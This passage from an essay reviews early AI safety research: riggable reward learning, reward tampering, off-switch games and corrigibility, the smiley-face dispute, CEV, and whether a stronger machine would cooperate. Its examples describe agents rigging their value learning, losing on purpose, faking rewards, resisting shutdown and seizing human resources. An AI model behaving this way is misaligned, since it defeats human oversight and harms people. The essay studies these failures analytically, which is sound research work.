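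*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) gives a more alarming example of the problem. An agent is split evenly between valuing cakes and valuing deaths, and can produce either one cake or three deaths. It can ask which value is right, and has worked out that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it will stay undecided and cause three deaths, which score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it doesn't ask. An agent that preferred to ask could influence the answer by choosing whom to ask, waiting until they were tired, or bribing them.

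Armstrong's remedy is a rule called "conservation of expected ethics". Whatever the agent does, the probability it will later assign to a utility function must, on average, equal the probability it assigns now. The rule must hold both overall and given any fact the agent might learn. Otherwise, an agent could keep cake and death at 50% each and still arrange for the right answer to be whichever was easier. Armstrong didn't know how to build an agent that obeys the full rule, and suspected the rule might be too strict to be useful.

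In 2020, Armstrong returned to the subject with Jan Leike, Shane Legg and Laurent Orseau. Their paper, *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, calls a learning process "riggable" if the agent's actions can shift what it expects to learn. They tested this on a small grid, where an agent could collect money (worth 10 if its proper career was banking) or a stethoscope (worth 1 if its proper career was medicine). Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The agent could ask a parent which career was right, and it already knew what each parent would say.

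When both parents were going to say "doctor", the agent avoided them and took the money. It valued this at 4.9, because without an answer it still gave banking a 50% chance. Its true score was −0.1, and going straight for the stethoscope would have earned 0.9. When the mother was going to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent went to the mother for an answer it already knew, and then took the money. The walk reduced its score from 9.9 to 9.5, but her answer confirmed banking, the goal it preferred.

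Blocking riggable learning isn't quite enough. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white at chess and wants white to win, or plays black and wants black to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals without swapping sides, so that it will want its opponent to win. Each goal keeps its 50% chance, so the process isn't riggable, but the agent will make the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. They therefore want a stronger condition, called "uninfluenceable", which requires the right goal to depend only on facts about the environment that the agent can't affect.

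One way to get this is to tell the machine to maximise whatever reward people would have written down and put in an envelope if they had never turned the machine on. It could still forge a note, but the forgery would not be evidence of what they would have written. This looks like the right fix for the machine that asks leading questions, but people would lose much of their freedom to correct the machine as they go along. A process that they can modify while the machine is running will almost certainly be riggable, as Armstrong and colleagues admit, so the designers have to settle most of it in advance.

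### Can reward serve as evidence?

Everitt and Hutter tried to keep the convenience of reward without making it the goal. In their "value reinforcement learning", a person still sends rewards, but the agent treats them as evidence about the person's utility function. On its own, this change leaves the agent behaving like an ordinary reinforcement learner. When the agent gets reward r in some state, it discards every utility function that doesn't give that state the value r, so the state's expected utility always equals its reward.

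An example with a chess program shows the consequence. The program is unsure whether it should want to win. It assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function that scores a loss as −1 and probability 1/3 to one that scores a loss as +1. Both functions score a neutral position as 0. The program can lose on purpose and set its sensor to report a reward of 1. That report rules out the first function, so the program concludes that losing was right and values the game at 1.

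Their solution relies on the agent being able to predict its reward in two ways. It can predict what the sensor will report, and it can work out what reward a state should get by averaging over the utility functions it considers possible. The two predictions agree when the sensor works but differ when it is stuck at 1. Everitt and Hutter forbid any action that might lead to a state where the predictions differ, and they prove that an agent limited in this way gains nothing by shifting its beliefs about the utility function. Losing the chess game is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the program avoids it. The most attractive part of the proposal is that designers don't have to list which actions count as tampering.

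In a toy world with 20 states, the ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state with a faked maximum reward. The restricted agent kept to the permitted actions, which under most settings left its sensor intact. But the proof covers only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and it requires the two predictions to match whenever the sensor is working. How to guarantee this for a realistic agent was still an open question. Everitt and Hutter suggested calibrating the agent in a few situations where its designers know the sensor is honest. That might work for a while, but if the agent later met very different situations, its predictions could disagree even when the sensor was working, and it would then have to avoid good actions.

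### Does uncertainty about values make a machine safer?

Dewey left AGI-11 thinking that most people understood the case against powerful reinforcement learners but almost nobody thought the problem was urgent. Within six years, value learning had become an ordinary research topic, in two quite different forms.

The first is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed in 2016. A person and a robot share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is, so the robot has to learn it from what the person does. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the robot keeps a probability for each possible goal and updates it after each human action. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the person's preferences change from round to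 round. Both develop the idea of the value learner.

The second form is learning from human preferences. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Leike, Legg and others asked people to choose between short clips of an agent's behavior, fitted a reward function to their choices, and trained the agent to maximize it. Developers later trained chatbots in much the same way. The learned function usually gives a single score with no estimate of uncertainty, and training pushes the system toward high scores. This makes the system closer to the reinforcement learner Dewey warned about than to Dewey's proposed value learner.

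The main safety argument for keeping the doubt comes from the "off-switch game", which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017. Suppose a robot has a plan that is worth +10 to its owner with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the owner stops only bad plans, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore does better when its owner has a working off switch, because the owner can use information that the robot lacks.

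This reasoning weakens if the owner makes mistakes or the robot is too sure of itself, as *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes. If the owner decides wrongly 10% of the time, the robot above would still wait, since waiting would be worth 5. But a robot that is 95% sure of its plan expects 9 from acting at once and only 8.5 from waiting, so it would rather disable the switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves more generally that a robot with an imperfectly rational human will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. The 95% robot is uncertain too, but not enough to wait. A machine that learns well will also lose its uncertainty over time, and with it its reason to defer.

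*The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a result by Garber and colleagues that even an agent with the right goals may resist shutdown when it knows things its overseer doesn't. This complicates plans to supervise machines that know more than their overseers.

A more basic objection is that the game starts with a robot that already wants whatever its owner wants. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls building such a robot "a difficult open problem", and proposes a way to alter any goal so that the agent accepts being shut down or having its goal changed. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead adds a small set of fixed utilities, including one that protects the off switch. Elliott Thornley would train agents to have no preference between running for a longer and a shorter time, and these agents also would not need to be uncertain about their goal. *Why AI Safety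 Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for both uncertainty about the goal and gaps in the agent's preferences.

These proposals are consistent with the proof that uncertainty is necessary, because that proof covers only robots whose sole motive is their owner's utility. A machine with a separate reason to accept shutdown doesn't need to be uncertain. Uncertainty still seems useful in systems that learn from people, since it gives them a reason to ask before acting. But it seems a poor choice as the only safeguard, because it protects people least when the machine is confident and wrong.

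Uncertainty also doesn't help if the machine is uncertain about the wrong thing. *The Specification Trap* (2025) accepts that assistance games improve on a fixed target, but points out that the robot is uncertain only about which utility function a person has, not about whether the person has one. Dewey's value learner has the same limitation. Every candidate in its pool is a utility function, and no amount of evidence can lead it to a description of human values that the pool leaves out.

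## Must a safe machine learn human values in full detail?

Dewey left open which utility functions belong in a value learner's pool. In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky argues that the right function is long and complicated, and that a superintelligence using a simplified version could ruin the future. "Friendly AI" is his term for a self-improving superintelligence that reliably produces good outcomes.

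The paper begins with a student whose program was supposed to add up the price of some apples and carrots. It always printed zero, because it printed the total before calculating it. The student thought the computer should put the instructions in the right order, since anyone could see what he meant. Yudkowsky thinks people make the same mistake when they imagine an AI as a servant that reads its instructions and interprets them sensibly. The AI is its code, so nothing else inside the machine will correct the code if it is wrong.

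The futurist Ray Kurzweil wrote that no purely technical strategy could make AI safe, because a greater intelligence would always get around measures designed by a lesser one. Yudkowsky replies with a thought experiment about a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse it, because he doesn't want people to die and can foresee what he would do after taking it. As Omohundro had argued, a machine that starts with good goals has the same reason to keep them. This also applies to a machine whose goals are slightly wrong.

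Telling the machine to do what its programmers mean doesn't avoid the problem, since somebody has to write that instruction in code too. If a machine maximises its programmers' satisfaction with its code, rewiring their brains might be easier than improving the code.

### The smiley-face dispute

Yudkowsky's main example of a proposal that would go wrong was *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), a column in a computer graphics magazine. Hibbard wanted machines whose most basic emotion was love for all humans. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Designers would then use what these machines had learned as the source of reward for more intelligent ones. Hibbard preferred this to fixed laws of robotics because he could imagine a superintelligent lawyer finding the loopholes. He also warned against maximising average happiness, which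 might reward a machine for letting unhappy people die.

Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. The two had been arguing about this since at least 2003, when the example was tiny mannequins (Hibbard, 2003, *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*). In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard called the scenario contradictory because it needs a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face. He argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, it would recognize human expressions better than a person could.

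In his AGI-11 paper, Yudkowsky addresses this question with an example in which a trainer shows a machine a smiling man, a cat, a frowning woman, a smiling woman and a snowy mountain, and marks only the two smiling people as positive. He suggests calling the concept it learns "G0034", because calling it "happiness" assumes that the training worked. Many different rules fit these pictures. Even a million more like them might not rule out a rule that also counts a molecular smiley face as positive, if none of them showed one. The machine may be able to distinguish the molecule from a person, but it will still classify both as positive if that is the rule it learned.

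Yudkowsky (2006) had added in *Two draft papers* that a machine early in its development can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody gets a chance to mark them as wrong. Once it can make them, the vast number of smiles will far outweigh people's frowns.

According to Yudkowsky's next reply, Hibbard complained that these were specific examples, not a demonstration of a general problem. Hibbard was right that Yudkowsky hadn't shown that every learning method would fail this way. But a designer needs some reason to believe that a particular method will succeed, and the machine's great intelligence isn't one. Ruling out tiny faces wouldn't be enough either, since the machine could still fill the galaxy with life-size smiling faces.

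Hibbard eventually withdrew the proposal, but for a different reason. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he conceded that the machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy, and he credited Hutter and Dewey with the general point. He still rejected the smiley-face argument, though he now considered it moot.

Yudkowsky had made a similar point in the 2003 exchange, saying that a euphoria drug would also satisfy the goal of Hibbard's machine. Hibbard (2006) answered a later version of this objection by distinguishing lasting well-being from drugged ecstasy. That distinction doesn't help if the machine can also change what gives people lasting well-being. The disagreement appears to have ended amicably. In *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, Hibbard lists a Singularity Institute prize for the 2012 paper that replaced his old proposal, and he became a research associate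 at the institute the same month.

### Is a nearly complete list good enough?

The philosopher William Frankena listed things people value for their own sake, among them life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. Even if designers could define every item exactly and give each the right weight, Yudkowsky wouldn't trust a superintelligence with the list, because something might be missing. The chess computer Deep Blue wasn't designed to control how many pieces stood on black squares, but that number kept changing as it played to win. Similarly, a machine designed to promote only life and happiness might rewire people so that they no longer needed freedom to be happy. Yudkowsky compares an incomplete list to a ten-digit phone number with one wrong digit, since getting most of it right doesn't achieve most of the result.

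Whether the comparison holds depends on how values combine. Say there are ten values and 100 units of resources to divide among them, and each value adds the square root of what it receives to the total. An even split gives a total of 31.6. A machine that overlooks one value and splits everything evenly among the other nine gets 30, about 95% of the best result. But if the total is the ten amounts multiplied together, overlooking one value makes the total zero.

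Freedom and happiness may be closer to the second case, since many people would see little value in a happy life without any freedom. Yudkowsky claims only that a 90% accurate utility function may not produce 90% of the value, and doesn't show that human values in general work like the second case. The first case also assumes that the machine merely neglects the missing value. If the machine's other aims lead it to damage that value, the loss could be much larger.

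### Whose wishes should the machine follow?

Yudkowsky thought the list of human values was too long for anyone to write, so he wanted the machine to learn it by studying how people think, perhaps by inspecting their brains. The machine would then have to resolve the inconsistencies in what it learned. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes this process, usually called CEV. In the paper's simplest example, a man called Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B.

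CEV applies this to everyone. The machine works out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up together for longer. It then acts where these wishes agree. The strength and clarity of a wish count as well as the number of people who share it, so a strong and clear wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one of 60%. The machine also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

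Yudkowsky defended including everyone by imagining terrorists who are writing a superintelligence and sincerely want to avoid a mistake. He would advise them not to trust their present values, and to ask what all of humanity would want on reflection. They would presumably give him the same advice, so he should follow it too.

Waser's paper, *Rational Universal Benevolence*, attacks nearly every part of this plan. Evolution makes creatures in different circumstances differ, so Waser sees little reason to expect human wishes to converge. He argues that a machine that imposes a common answer will harm everyone who wanted something else. His best evidence is a passage in which Yudkowsky imagines that only 20% of people turn out to care about kindness. The other 80% might then vote to disenfranchise them, which Yudkowsky calls "a real possibility".

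The objection about convergence overlooks a safeguard. If people's extrapolated wishes are too chaotic, the machine is supposed to call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down, so disagreement should leave people without its help but not coerce them. This doesn't protect the 20%, because the selfish majority may agree with one another. Yudkowsky refused to build in a bill of rights because he guessed that he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong. He did consider a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only accept or reject it. Waser's fear for minorities is therefore reasonable, but he goes too far when he presents disenfranchisement as part of the solution.

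Waser also objected that a Friendly AI would have no rights and no goals of its own. He would make cooperation the highest rule for everyone. In his view, anything that has goals and can learn to pursue them better deserves moral consideration, whether person or machine. Those who accept the rule may put their own survival first and want whatever they like, as long as they don't endanger cooperation. They may also punish anyone who exploits others. Because the rule is a limit rather than a goal to maximise, it leaves room for people and machines to want different things.

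This is an advantage over a machine that optimises one goal for the whole world, but the proposal is less simple than Waser suggests. Somebody still has to define cooperation, exploitation and fair punishment for the machine, and those words are no easier to put into code than "happiness". Waser also allows others to overrule someone who is immature or irrational, provided a future rational version of that person would be certain to agree. To apply this exception, the machine would have to work out what people would want if they could think better, as it would under CEV.

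His concern for the machine's rights has held up better. Dale and Saad note in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that if some AI systems have moral standing, aligning them might inevitably violate their rights, for example by denying them a say in their own values.

### Would a much stronger machine still cooperate?

Waser thought that a sufficiently intelligent machine would want to cooperate in any case, because conflict wastes resources and allies are useful. Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman had argued in 2010 that such benevolence lasts only between parties of roughly equal power. According to Cannon's summary of Fox's talk in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010), it depends on others being able to monitor, punish and reward, and people may be unable to do that to a superintelligence.

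Whether a machine gains more by trading with people or by seizing their resources depends on how strong it is. For example, people might control resources worth 100 to the machine, while trading with them is worth 30. If the two sides are evenly matched and the machine would lose 80 in a war, seizing everything is worth only 20, so it trades. If it is so much stronger that it would lose only 5, seizing everything is worth 95, which is more than it gains by trading.

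Waser replied that no machine can be sure that a stronger one, perhaps its own offspring, won't later punish it for abusing its power. In the example, a 1% chance of losing a future worth 10,000 is an expected loss of 100, which is more than the machine could gain from seizure. But the argument works only if the newcomer cares how the machine treated people. It may not care, or it may want the same resources. The machine could also reduce the risk by preventing anyone from building a rival. Waser also replied that humans pay less attention to differences in power as they become more moral, but humans already have moral feelings, and a machine may not.

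Very unequal partners sometimes coexist. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* gives the example of gut bacteria, which people house in return for help with digestion. Ethiopian wolves leave young gelada monkeys alone, apparently because the monkeys make rodents easier to find. In both cases the weaker party provides something the stronger one can't easily get elsewhere.

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett similarly expects misaligned AI systems to campaign for legal rights, find jobs and trade with people, because specialisation benefits both sides. That seems plausible as long as the machines need human labour or institutions. It is less reassuring about a machine that can do all the work more cheaply itself and has other uses for the land and energy people live on. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares emphasise in *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds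 It*, that such a machine would be dangerous because of indifference, not malice. Waser's own example of an uneven conflict was between humans and rainforests, which people destroy even though he may be right that doing so is wasteful.

Designers could try to make the machine follow the rule of cooperation even when cooperating didn't serve its interests. This would meet Fox and Shulman's objection, but the designers would have to define cooperation precisely enough for a superintelligence, which is the problem Yudkowsky started with.

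### Who would control the intelligence?

Hibbard worried at least as much about who would have powerful machines as about what goals the machines would have. *Societies of Intelligent Agents*, one of his two papers in the proceedings, models people as reinforcement learners who can exchange reward, much like money. It defines a language as a channel of short messages that helps the listener earn more reward, and an agent has learned a language when it can teach it to another agent. If agents can also buy more information-processing capacity, Hibbard expects their intelligence to diverge until the most intelligent speak languages the others can never learn.

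He offered this as a hypothesis, and a feedback loop between wealth and intelligence isn't enough to guarantee it. If two people start with intelligence 1 and 2 and both gain 10% in each round, the second will always be twice as intelligent as the first. The ratio grows if the rate of growth rises with intelligence. For example, if the rate is 10% multiplied by a person's current level, the second person will be about 4.6 times as intelligent as the first after five rounds.

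Hibbard wanted any human or machine with more than natural human intelligence to need a licence, granted only if their values met certain standards of altruism. He also wanted the public to debate such rules and decide on them democratically. In 2001 he had compared them to safety regulations for cars and household chemicals, and expected them to be popular. By AGI-11 he was less hopeful. In the abstract of his workshop talk, he predicted political support for preventing AI from wireheading or taking control of everyone, but thought politics would probably favour teaming AI with the rich and powerful.

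Licensing wouldn't solve Yudkowsky's problem, because an inspector would need a way to tell whether a machine's values were altruistic. Hibbard's worry would remain even if that problem were solved, since a machine that perfectly understood its owner's wishes could help a dictator very effectively. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly lists AI-enabled autocracies and digital beings worthy of moral consideration among the challenges to prepare for in addition to alignment.

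Hibbard's other paper, *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments*, is about measuring intelligence, not safety. It uses a guessing game in which an agent tries to predict the next 0 or 1 from an opponent that tries to be unpredictable. In the version for finite machines, an agent's score is the largest number m such that it eventually predicts every opponent with up to m internal states. An earlier measure by Legg and Hutter gave most weight to simple environments, but Hibbard thought complex ones should get the most weight.

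### Do language models already know what people value?

No program in 2011 could discuss ethics sensibly, but OpenAI's language model GPT-4 could do so in 2023. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that this should make Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI more optimistic. He distinguishes between producing a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person and making a machine act on its judgments. In his view, MIRI had expected both to be hard, and GPT-4 was well on the way to solving the first. People could ask it whether an outcome was good and get a usable answer, whereas a machine that merely understood human values might lie or say nothing.

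In 2017, Soares was still using the film *Fantasia* to explain the problem. Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI, but Barnett doesn't expect language models to fail so badly at such a task.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought a superintelligence would have trouble modelling reality accurately. Soares, whom Barnett quotes, also remembered the argument differently. In his account, an AI would easily learn what people value from Wikipedia and from watching them, but "the hard bit is in making it care".

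The AGI-11 paper partly supports both accounts. Yudkowsky expected that a machine could learn human values by reasoning about how people think, so he can't have believed that a superintelligence would be ignorant of them. But he also doubted that the available training examples would be enough to teach a machine what does and doesn't count as happiness. Language models have done better at this than a reader of the paper would have expected. Asked whether a galaxy of molecular smiley faces is a happy one, a current model will almost certainly answer no, although its training data probably included this example.

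Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand better judgement than a human's, and inconsistent with what MIRI wrote earlier. The charge of inconsistency doesn't fit the AGI-11 paper, which is about whether a learned concept would still be right about new cases that a superintelligence had thought of. Nobody has tested ordinary human judgement on such cases. The self-grading experiment by Africa and Ting shows on a small scale how a judge can fail once its grades become the reward. A stronger judge that is separate from the system it grades might be more reliable. But a model that answers people's questions well may still judge badly when another system is searching for whatever it scores most highly.

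Barnett also pointed out that GPT-4 usually did what people meant, which is evidence about its behavior as well as its knowledge. Later models have a mixed record. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3 presumably have a similar understanding of what users want, so the difference in how often they reward hack probably comes from what training led them to do with that understanding.

Yudkowsky and Soares now mostly emphasize this second problem. In *If Anyone Builds It*, they argue that current methods can give a superintelligence an enormous variety of goals, which researchers can't easily predict or shape. Yudkowsky has also lowered the standard he set in 2011. In a later essay that Barnett quotes, he writes that he isn't asking for a machine with exactly human values, and that existing techniques aren't on course to produce even a machine that is less than almost certain to kill everyone.
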